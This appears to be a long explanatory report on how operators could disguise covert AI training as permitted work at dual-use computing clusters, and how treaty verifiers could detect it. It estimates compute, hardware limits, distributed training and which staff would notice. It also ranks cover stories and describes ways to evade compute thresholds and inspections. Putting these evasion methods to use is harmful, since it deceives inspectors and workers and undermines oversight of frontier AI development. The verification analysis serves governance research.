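# Cover stories for covert AI training in dual-use computing clusters

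## What a cover story for AI training must conceal

A cover story for covert AI training is a false or incomplete account of a computing cluster's purpose. It explains what staff, customers and inspectors can see while hiding that some of the machines are training an AI model in breach of an agreement. The clusters at issue are dual-use. Their owners built them for a permitted purpose, such as running a chatbot, renting computing power to businesses or simulating the climate, but the same chips could train a frontier model (one about as capable as the best in existence).

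The operator runs the cluster and declares its purpose. The verifier, who may be an inspector, an auditor or a foreign government, has to judge whether the declared purpose is true. Knowing participants are the people inside the organisation who are aware of the prohibited training. Deceived workers are those who support the training without knowing about it, such as the technician who replaces failed chips or the accountant who pays for the electricity. An employee who starts to doubt the cover story has to make the same judgement as an inspector, usually after seeing less of the site.

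### Training, inference and the units of computing

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights, while inference uses them unchanged to produce answers for users. Each inference request can run mostly independently of the others.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the most synchronised. The developer splits a very large set of text and other data across thousands of chips. Each chip works out how the weights should change to predict its share of the data better, the chips combine these changes, and all of them start the next step from the same updated weights. A slow chip therefore delays the rest. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more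 likely. Producing each attempt, called a rollout, is the same computation as inference.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the data, and inference takes about two. Pretraining a model that uses a trillion weights for each token on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. No chip reaches its advertised peak speed on real work, and utilisation is the share of that peak a workload achieves. A run's total FLOP is therefore the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times utilisation.

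Job records measure computing in a cruder unit, the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whether the chip was busy or idle. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a database of such records for all the computing they use. In the paper's mock-up, one research job takes 96,000 GPU-hours. Its entry lists the user, the chip type, the model, the data and the type of workload, and an operator hiding AI training would want to control how the workload is labeled.

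### What the proposed agreements would forbid

As of December 2026, no treaty limiting AI training is in force. There are only proposals, and they differ in what a cheat would need to hide.

The strictest detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft also bans concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities, with an example limit of 16 H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a common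 yardstick for computing capacity.)

The MIRI draft would let existing models keep serving the public, so large clusters could lawfully keep running inference, and covert training could be passed off as that work. Chip monitoring under the draft therefore starts with distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips to do this. Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will does not yet exist.

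*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a deal under which training continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the scenario in July 2026 with the subtitle Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach the deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and companies in many countries advance slowly together, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that companies would train and host models in licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise in step. A verifier would then have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which looks harder than distinguishing training from inference because the two kinds of training can be physically identical.

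### Hidden sites and hidden purposes

A state or company could break either agreement by building or keeping a data centre that the other parties do not know about, or by hiding the purpose of one they do know about. Hiding a site fails once somebody finds it and recognises what it is. When only the purpose is hidden, the site's location is known, the power contract is genuine and most of the staff answered an ordinary job advertisement. Only the account of what the chips are doing is false. Cover stories of the kind described above protect hidden purposes. Hidden sites are a separate problem, useful here mainly for comparing scale.

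Plan A's supplement on covert projects attempts that estimate, in a passage a reader quoted in the discussion beneath a follow-up post on *Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply defending the plan adds that this figure makes no allowance for detection, and according to the post, members of the team had different intuitions and remain quite uncertain. Astral Codex Ten puts the untraceable share at 1.5%, just above the top of the quoted range.

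Past chip smuggling is some reason to take such numbers seriously. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. These figures show that large diversions happen, but evading export controls is a different task from evading a treaty with inspectors, so they are of little use for estimating how many diversions would go undetected in a search.

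Declared sites hold far more compute than hidden ones. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that a state could declare. A state that owned a fifth of the world's AI compute would match the top of the supplement's range by misusing about 7% of its declared chips. An agreement could therefore expose hidden sites and still leave open the larger opportunity for covert training, if inspectors accepted declared purposes on trust.

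Secret training is more exposed to scrutiny at a known site than at a hidden one. Inspectors can enter the site, and customers and suppliers keep their own records. The cluster must also do enough of its declared work to look legitimate, which leaves fewer chips for secret training.

### What a verifier has to establish

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly, as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break down the task of verifying what they call large-scale compute use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. They drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and assume a state determined to conceal its violations.

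Their framework has two goals. The first is to verify that declared uses comply with the rules, which means checking that models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for the use of every known data centre, and separately establishing that nobody has a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips.

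An operator can hide a training run by declaring it under a false description, such as customer inference, or by leaving it out of the declaration and hoping that nobody compares the declared work with what the cluster could have done. A verifier therefore needs to check each job's description to detect mislabelled runs, and compare the total with the cluster's capacity to detect omitted ones. On the related question of treaty rules, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only coarse totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to rule out covert development.

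Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own once fully built. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips do. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips so that it can be compared with the declared work. Analog sensors could measure quantities such as power use to check whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence activities. The technical layers require known chips, so they are more useful for detecting a hidden purpose than a hidden site, while the human layers can help with both.

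They consider the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices." A cover story is meant to reduce the number and increase the loyalty. Each person it deceives is one fewer accomplice, and the operator can choose the few who remain for their loyalty. But deceived workers have never agreed to keep the secret, so if the story stops making sense to them, only the usual deterrents to speaking up hold them back.

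Assessments differ on how much of this a verifier could use now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is more hopeful, arguing that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the chip-based and external devices until research makes substantial progress, though the human layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy and that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. These positions are compatible, since a method can be feasible in principle and still need years of engineering.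 A shutdown would also rule out most cover stories, because an operator cannot pass off training as other work on a cluster without power, but the problem would return when the parties wanted to restart their data centres.

### A running example

Consider an operator that declares a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips as an inference service. It secretly gives 30% of them to training, where they reach 40% utilisation. Each H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The secret share therefore delivers

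100,000 × 0.30 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

Neither the size nor the chip is far-fetched. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiles data on more than 500 systems, reports that the leading ones contain more than 100,000 AI chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that in December 2025 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters. At the rate above, runs of different sizes would take this long:

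| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on the secret share | GPU-hours | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 14 minutes | 7,000 | Monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^24 | 23 hours | 700,000 | Prohibition begins in the same draft |
| 10^26 | 97 days | 70 million | The trillion-weight model described above |
| 5 × 10^26 | 16 months | 350 million | Roughly the largest known runs of 2025 |
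| 2 × 10^27 | More than 5 years | 1.4 billion | The same runs after one more year of growth at the past rate |

The last two rows are the least certain because developers seldom publish the compute behind their newest models. Outside estimates of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, are among the few reference points for the top of the range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. If that growth continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A slow run would also fall behind while it was under way. At the same growth rate, if an operator began a 16-month run sized to match the largest runs at its start, the largest runs would use six to seven times as much compute by the time it finished.

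So the example cluster, using 30% of its chips, probably could not keep up with the largest open projects on compute alone. But it would cross the MIRI draft's prohibited threshold within a day, and if an agreement had stopped everyone else, the frontier would no longer be advancing. The operator could also go faster if it could train in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the 16-bit figure, so training in 8-bit at the same utilisation would halve every time in the table.

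The operator cannot easily reduce the total GPU-hours a training run needs. At a given speed and utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, however the operator schedules them. On 30% of the cluster, which supplies 720,000 GPU-hours a day, the run lasts a little over three months. Cutting the secret share to 10% makes each day's discrepancy smaller, but the run then lasts about 290 days, and the operator has to maintain the cover story through three times as many shift changes, electricity bills and inspections.

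## Checking whether the declared cluster could train a frontier model

It helps for a verifier to start with the hardware, because rebuilding a network takes an operator months, while relabeling a job takes a minute. Six things matter, in this order: the number and type of chips, the memory on each chip, the number formats they support, the bandwidth between them, storage speed, and the site's total power. A shortfall in one of these seldom rules out training. It more often makes the run longer, and the verifier then has to work out by how much.

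### Chips, memory and number formats

The number and type of chips set how long a run takes, and an operator cannot wait indefinitely. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from MIRI, takes the limit from a 2022 model by Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_chips + g_software + g_spending)

The three terms are continuous yearly growth rates for chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. A run longer than T will be outperformed by one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money. At recent growth rates, T is about 4.5 months. Under the MIRI draft agreement, which would slow all three, Rahman puts T at 740 days.

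These limits give a minimum chip count. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 21,000 H100s to finish in 4.5 months, or about 4,000 to finish in 740 days. A run at the MIRI draft's prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP needs only 40 H100s over 740 days. The chip count can therefore rule out frontier training at a small cluster, but almost any cluster worth inspecting has enough chips for a run the draft prohibits. Developers already get more compute from their chips by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

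The next thing to check is memory, because training has to store much more than the weights. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 16 bytes for each weight. Two hold the weight itself, two hold its gradient (the direction in which it should change), four hold a more precise master copy, and eight hold running averages that smooth the changes. Inference needs only two bytes or fewer for each weight, plus working space for each conversation. A trillion-weight model therefore needs at least 16 terabytes to train, which is the memory of 200 H100s, but its weights fit on 25 for inference.

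Chips of the same speed can differ widely in memory. In Rahman's hardware tables, 17 of Google's TPU v6e chips match 50 of Nvidia's older A100s in 16-bit speed, but the Google chips have 544 gigabytes of memory in total and the A100s have 4,000. A developer with little memory per chip can split the model across more chips, though the chips must then exchange more data. Training becomes impossible only when no group of well-connected chips can hold one copy of the model.

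Number formats matter because training makes many tiny changes to the weights. In a coarse format, many of those changes round to zero and have no effect. Developers therefore do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, or more recently partly in 8-bit ones, and keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit. Inference works with coarser numbers, so a chip that handles only low-precision integers can run a chatbot well but be nearly useless for pretraining.

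Advertised speeds can lead a verifier to underestimate or overestimate a cluster's capacity for AI training. Supercomputer rankings use the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific simulation, which gives the Swiss machine Alps 435 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) puts Alps's peak in the 16-bit arithmetic of AI training at 10,644 petaFLOP/s, about 24 times as high. Vendors of AI chips sometimes overstate speed by assuming the chip can skip zeros in the data, which ordinary training does not allow. The 16-bit figure that Raffi and colleagues give for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips works out at 5,000 teraFLOP/s per chip. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which measures a real training run on the closely related B300, uses 2,250 teraFLOP/s.

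### Links, storage and power

In ordinary pretraining, the chips have to combine their gradients at every step, and steps are short. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss researchers trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, on the Alps supercomputer. At full scale, 4,096 chips completed a step of 16.8 million tokens roughly every six seconds. The gradients of a model that size fill 140 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take about three hours to send once. On Alps, each chip has a 200-gigabit-per-second link and sends only the gradients for its own part of the model, and much of the sending overlaps with computation.

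Links inside a server or rack are faster still. On Alps, any two chips in the same server share 1,200 gigabits a second, and in a GB300 rack each of the 72 chips has about 14,000. Developers place the parts of the model that exchange data most often on the same server, and use the slower network for the rest.

Raffi and colleagues measured how much time communication between chips takes on six systems with up to 2,400 chips. Once a job spread beyond a single server, communication took from 30% to more than 70% of the run time under several common ways of dividing the work. One method, which fetches shared weights while the chips are still computing, kept that share below 10%. Their benchmark replaces the arithmetic with pauses timed to each chip's peak speed. Real arithmetic takes longer, so the true share of communication is probably lower. Even so, poor links between racks can easily double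 the length of a run if engineers divide the work badly, but add little time if they divide it well.

Storage is less of a barrier than people often assume. The Apertus training data filled 63 terabytes, and reading it once during the run requires an average of about 12 megabytes a second, which a laptop could manage. But speeds on Alps were unsteady because thousands of processes were reading at once from a file system that other scientists were also using. Speeds became steady only after the engineers moved the data to solid-state drives.

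Developers also save the state of a training run regularly, because chips fail. Rahman cites Meta's 2024 figure for Llama 3.1, now dated, of one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 30,000 secret chips in the running example would have a failure every hour and 40 minutes. The Apertus team saved every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes, and each save of a model that size is about a terabyte. A cluster with slow storage would have to save less often and repeat more work after each failure, but an operator can buy faster drives more easily than anything else on the list.

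Finally, the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. According to *Apertus* (2025), the main run used about 6 million GPU-hours and 5 gigawatt-hours, or 0.83 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site can run about 12,000 such chips at once, however many are installed. Too little power also slows the chips that do run. Coles and colleagues found that power rather than heat limited the Alps chips during training, and they gained speed by shifting some of each chip's power budget from memory to arithmetic. However, an inference service needs a similar supply, so ample power is of little help in determining which kind of work a site does. Using variations in power draw to distinguish the two is a separate test.

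### Inference clusters

An inference service does not need fast links between racks, because each copy of the model fits in one server or rack and answers its own users. Ord (2025) similarly argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that serving a model does not require the large central facility that pretraining does. If a declared inference cluster has a fast network joining tens of thousands of chips, the verifier should ask why. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as a plan to rent the chips out for training later.

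The cluster is weaker without that network, but modern racks partly make up for this. By Rahman's figures, a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's GB200 has 13,824 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough to hold everything needed to train a model of about 860 billion weights. The racks would then only have to exchange updates, and the results on slow links below show that they can do this much less often than every step.

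Some inference-only chips reach high speed by keeping the weights in a small memory on the chip itself. At 250 megabytes per chip, holding the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight model would take 64,000 chips, and the number formats these chips support may not suit gradients. The claim that a cluster of such chips cannot pretrain a frontier model is therefore believable, provided that the verifier has inspected the chips and not just the purchase orders.

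The same claim is much weaker for reinforcement learning, where most of the machines produce rollouts that don't depend on one another. Each of these machines sends back text, at a few bytes per token, and occasionally receives a new copy of the weights. For a trillion-weight model in 16-bit form, that copy is two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link delivers in under half an hour. Pretraining over the same link would stall every few seconds. Rahman also judges reinforcement learning easier to spread over scattered hardware than pretraining.

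Part of the cluster still needs training-grade hardware. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing it, so if the developer trains on every rollout, the machines that update the weights do most of the arithmetic. But generation uses chips less efficiently. If it reached 10% utilisation and updating reached 40%, generation would occupy a little over half of the chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the speed of this stage depends on the supply of finished rollouts. An operator could therefore run generation on ordinary inference machines and keep a well-linked group of chips for the updates. A verifier who finds such a group inside an inference cluster should ask what it is for.

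How much this matters depends on reinforcement learning's share of a model's training, which has grown. Ord relays a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in building Grok 4. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI found that compute for training models to reason had been growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. According to the same article, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, rose from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used only a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

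Rahman lists that pretraining at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took roughly 7 × 10^23. The secret share in the running example would supply this in about 16 hours at 40% utilisation, or in a few days at the lower rates typical of generating text. An operator that may lawfully serve a strong model already has the result of pretraining, which takes most of the compute, and an inference cluster's hardware does little to stop it from improving that model. The MIRI draft addresses this problem with a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

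### Scientific supercomputers

Universities and national laboratories have published details of enough training runs to show what their machines can do. The figures below combine reported numbers with the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per weight per token.

| Machine and model | Chips used | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland: Apertus 70B (2025) | Up to 4,096 | About 32% | 6.7 × 10^24 |
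| Jean Zay, France: Lucie 7B (2024, history) | Some of 1,456 | About 5% | 1 × 10^23 |
| Aurora, United States: Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | 1,536 | – | 3 × 10^22 |
| JUPITER, Germany, and its prototype: open-sci-ref (2025) | Hundreds | 32–40% | 1 × 10^22 or less |

The Lucie figures come from *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Its count of 574,564 GPU-hours probably includes some time lost to restarts. The JUPITER figures come from *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025).

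On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues also trained a model with 220 billion weights, of which each token uses 10 billion. They ran it on up to 6,144 chips, about a tenth of the machine, and kept around 90% of the ideal speed-up. This shows that the software can use that many chips, but they stopped the largest models at 100 billion tokens, so it doesn't show that the laboratory has trained a large model to completion.

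Frontier, at Oak Ridge in the United States, has weaker connections. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) puts the bandwidth between its servers at half that of a comparable Nvidia system. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), one of its AMD chips doing nothing but multiplying large matrices reached 65% of its advertised peak speed, while an Nvidia A100 reached 90%. Researchers have still trained models on Frontier. The run in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which is mostly from December 2024 and so is also a historical example, processed 795 billion tokens in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours each.

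Low utilisation does not hold these machines back. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 21% for pretraining on new B300 chips in late 2026, which is below what Apertus reached on Alps. Meta reached 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, not far above Apertus, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses that range as its reference. The running example's 40% is therefore near the top of the published range.

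The machines have too few chips to train a frontier model quickly. Grok 4, the largest known training run according to Epoch AI, used some 74 times as much compute as Apertus. JUPITER has 23,536 chips. If its owners stopped all scientific work and trained at 32% utilisation, they would need five months to reach 10^26 FLOP and more than two years to match Grok 4. Alps would need 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP and more than four and a half years to match Grok 4. Aurora's theoretical 16-bit peak is about a quarter higher than JUPITER's, based on the server and chip counts in *AERIS* (2025).

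A scientific machine is thus a good cover for training that exceeds a low compute limit, but not for training that matches the frontier. Apertus, an open academic project, used nearly seven times the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. The full Alps system could reach that limit in three and a half days.

The verifier should count every chip on the network, not just those in the partition that the operator declares for AI. Coles and colleagues explain that software labels define the boundary between platforms on Alps, and that staff moved servers across it during the Apertus run to meet a deadline. A machine can also be used for training if it is free for only part of the day. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the successor models trained on 150 to 600 four-chip servers, and for part of the time only at night and on weekends.

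### Commercial clouds and slow links

A cloud company that rents chips for AI training has to offer everything on the list, so the hardware check cannot contradict its story. Watching only the famous AI companies does not help much either, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the largest data centers, a small share of capacity is enough for a serious training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the leading site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs every month, so one such run a month would take less than 5% of its capacity.

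Other customers' traffic can slow a hidden run, but not by enough to prevent it. When Raffi and colleagues ran several jobs side by side on JUPITER, one 224-chip job spread across the network lost about 15% of its speed on average. The loss fell to 5% when they placed its servers in regular groups. The worst sustained slowdown averaged 65%, for a job of about a thousand chips scattered over more than ten sections of the network on Italy's Leonardo. Inside a single GB300 rack, neighbouring jobs made almost no difference.

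Some clouds consist of many halls or sites joined by low-bandwidth connections. Recent research has weakened the argument, which an operator might make, that such sites cannot train one model together. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends only the overall change to a coordinator, which merges the changes from all sites and returns the result. The sites communicate only once in many steps, and they can compress what they send.

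In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the remaining need for sites to wait for each other. They trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights on eight groups of Google chips, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, and the models matched ordinarily trained ones on standard tests. The method also worked with a mixture of chip generations. In one experiment the team added groups intermittently to imitate capacity that becomes free at night, as it does in an inference service when demand drops. Doubling the number of groups in those periods cut the training time by a quarter without making the model worse.

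The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, from 2026, which has 73 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is about half the MIRI draft's threshold and roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Rahman reports that the machines compressed their updates 146-fold and spent 94.5% of their time computing, even though they communicated over the internet.

Anything larger has only been modeled. Rahman built a simulator for a developer who avoids registration under the MIRI draft by keeping every site below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The sites have home-grade connections of 100 megabits a second. The last column below gives the compute that one well-designed cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

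| Nominal compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent central compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Two efficiency losses grow with scale. First, copies of the model trained separately diverge, and their average is worse than a single run of the same total size would be. This is the largest loss in most of the simulated cases. Second, a small site can hold only a small model, so the developer trains it on far more data than it can use well. The numbers at the bottom of the table are uncertain because Rahman fitted the efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated by up to 250 times in the number of copies.

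The second loss is the reason for MIRI's proposed memory limit. The draft defined a registrable cluster by computing speed alone, so a developer could fill an unregistered site with 50 A100s, which are slow but have three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman proposes that any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes should also have to register. This would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The developer could train that smaller model and accept the inefficiency, or split a larger one across several sites and lose accuracy by compressing the traffic between them. Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many sites for the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the work,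 said the cost "nearly doubles", but the later figure is the one to use. A 50% higher cost would not deter a state, but five times as many sites would mean many more leases, deliveries and technicians that someone could notice.

A declared cloud loses less efficiency than these hidden networks because it has fewer, larger sites and faster connections. In the simulator, raising each link from 100 megabits to one gigabit per second increases the efficiency of a 10^25 FLOP run from 37% to 82%. A verifier should therefore expect slow links between halls to make a run longer, but should not take them as proof that no run is possible.

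### Ranking the cover stories

In the running example, a run of 10^26 FLOP on the 30,000 secret chips takes 39 days divided by utilisation, or 97 days at 40%. If weak links cut effective utilisation to 15%, the operator could wait about 260 days. Alternatively, it could keep to the original schedule by using 81% of the cluster instead of 30%, but that would leave little for the declared work. The table lists the cover stories from most to least physically plausible.

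| Declared purpose | What the hardware lacks | Effective utilisation | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Could it hide a frontier run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud renting chips for AI training | Nothing | 40% | 97 days | Yes |
| Inference service with fast links between racks | Nothing, though the links need explaining | 40% | 97 days | Yes |
| Either of these, with new chips and poorly tuned software | Nothing | 21%, as for Beam | 186 days | Yes, slowly |
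| Inference service or cloud in many weakly linked halls | Bandwidth | 15%, from 40% and Rahman's 37% | About 260 days | Possibly; reinforcement learning more easily |
| Scientific supercomputer | Chips | 32%, as for Apertus | 122 days on 30,000 chips, but 17 months on 30% of JUPITER | Only with most of the machine |
| Inference service on inference-only chips | Memory and number formats | – | Pretraining impractical | No, but it could produce rollouts |

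## Working out which staff would notice

An inference service with fast links between its racks has all the hardware a frontier training run needs, so inspecting the hardware cannot show whether the declared purpose is true. The staff know more, but most of them see only part of the site's work, so the verifier has to work out which of them see work that doesn't fit the cover story.

There may be many people to consider. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. Those lists probably omit most of the people who build and repair the data centres. These projects were also not secret, and a covert one could manage with fewer people by reusing published methods.

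The table below applies to the running example, a declared inference service of 100,000 H100s that secretly uses 30,000 of them for training. It sorts roles by how long a person could do the job properly while believing the declared purpose. Some people could do so for the whole run, and others only until a particular event, such as a failure that stops thousands of chips at once. The rest could not do so at all, because their task is the training itself. A job title can cover several tasks, so finance staff, researchers and executives each appear twice.

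| Role | What inference seems to explain | What would contradict it | What the person could report | How long the story holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and facilities staff | Power, cooling and cabling | A fast network joining whole halls | Drawings and cable routes | Throughout |
| Data-centre technicians | Failed chips and cables | One hall where every repair is urgent | Repair tickets for each hall | Throughout |
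| Procurement staff | Orders for chips, links and drives | Training-grade parts for an inference hall | Orders and delivery dates | Throughout |
| Customer support and sales | Real customers with real complaints | Refused orders while chips are supposedly free | Dates of refusals and slowdowns | Throughout |
| Security staff | Tight control over a valuable model | A restricted team with no known product | Names on the access list | Throughout |
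| Network engineers | Heavy traffic between servers | Thousands of servers sending and stopping together | Traffic on each link | Until an event |
| Hardware-reliability staff | A steady stream of faults | One fault that halts thousands of healthy chips | Times and servers affected | Until an event |
| Scheduler and platform administrators | Long reservations for a busy service | A huge block of chips that starts and stops as one | Its size, dates and owner | Until an event |
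| Storage staff | Model files and user records | Terabytes written at regular intervals | Volumes and times | Until an event |
| Cost accountants | Spending on a growing service | Millions of GPU-hours with no customer | The unexplained cost | Until an event |
| Kernel engineers | Faster arithmetic on each chip | A request for code that computes gradients | The request and its author | Until an event |
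| Evaluators | New versions to test before release | Gains too large for the declared changes | Scores and dates | Until an event |
| Researchers on small experiments | Work on cheaper inference | A request to test an idea on thousands of chips | The idea and who wanted it | Until an event |
| Executives outside the project | Reports of a profitable service | Figures they cannot reconcile | What colleagues told them | Until an event |
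| Training engineers | Nothing | The task itself | Size of the model, data and run | Never |
| Researchers who set the training recipe | Nothing | The task itself | The recipe and its purpose | Never |
| Executives who assign the chips | Nothing | Their own decision | Who ordered the run | Never |

### Staff who may never find out

Builders are poor witnesses to this kind of violation because they install power, cooling and cabling that a genuine inference service would also need. Baker and colleagues include construction workers, suppliers and finance staff among the employees who would know about a hidden data centre, but leave them out of their list for undeclared work at a known site. That list names researchers, officials, cluster managers and anyone who helps to fool the monitoring devices. Builders can still help inspectors check the layout. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a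 practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its drawings during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

A data-centre technician gets a ticket that gives a server's position and the part to replace. Chips fail under any heavy load, so the tickets are weak evidence of covert training. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering quickly from failures in large inference systems, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on IBM's AI clusters. If that rate applies to servers, the 12,500 eight-chip servers in the running example would have 250 to 625 failures a month whatever they were running.

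The urgency of repairs is a better clue. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-chip cluster in South Korea that trained a model with 102 billion weights. The run could not start with fewer than 60 servers, so the operators kept three spares. An inference service that loses one server in 60 serves slightly fewer users until somebody fixes it. A technician may therefore notice that repairs in one hall can never wait, but having an important customer there would also explain the urgency.

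Salespeople and support staff deal with a real service. With 30,000 chips missing, it has 70% of its declared capacity, and the shortage shows only when demand exceeds that. Even then, a salesperson who has to refuse an order seldom knows how many chips the company owns, so the refusal becomes evidence only when the verifier compares it with the chip count.

Security staff decide who may enter a room or open a file. They know that a restricted project exists and who belongs to it, but they don't need to know what it does. Their access list may be the most useful thing a deceived worker can offer, because it probably names most of the knowing participants.

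### Staff who find out when something happens

Pretraining is synchronised, so a single bad part can stop thousands of chips at once. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a 97-day run of 10^26 FLOP on the 30,000 secret chips would be interrupted about 1,400 times.

Reliability staff can resolve most failures from an error code, without learning what the chips were doing. But an engineer who has to explain why thousands of healthy chips stopped in the same second has seen something unusual for an inference service, where a broken chip normally takes down one copy of the model. A network or software fault could cause such a stop once in a real inference service, but daily stops would be harder to explain.

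Slow components can also reveal a training run. Lablup cites research on clusters of more than 10,000 chips, in which slow components affected 59% of training jobs that used 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed jobs by about a third on average. In an inference service, a slightly slow server delays only its own users, so if staff spend a long time looking for one, that is a reason to ask whether other machines were waiting for it, as they would in training.

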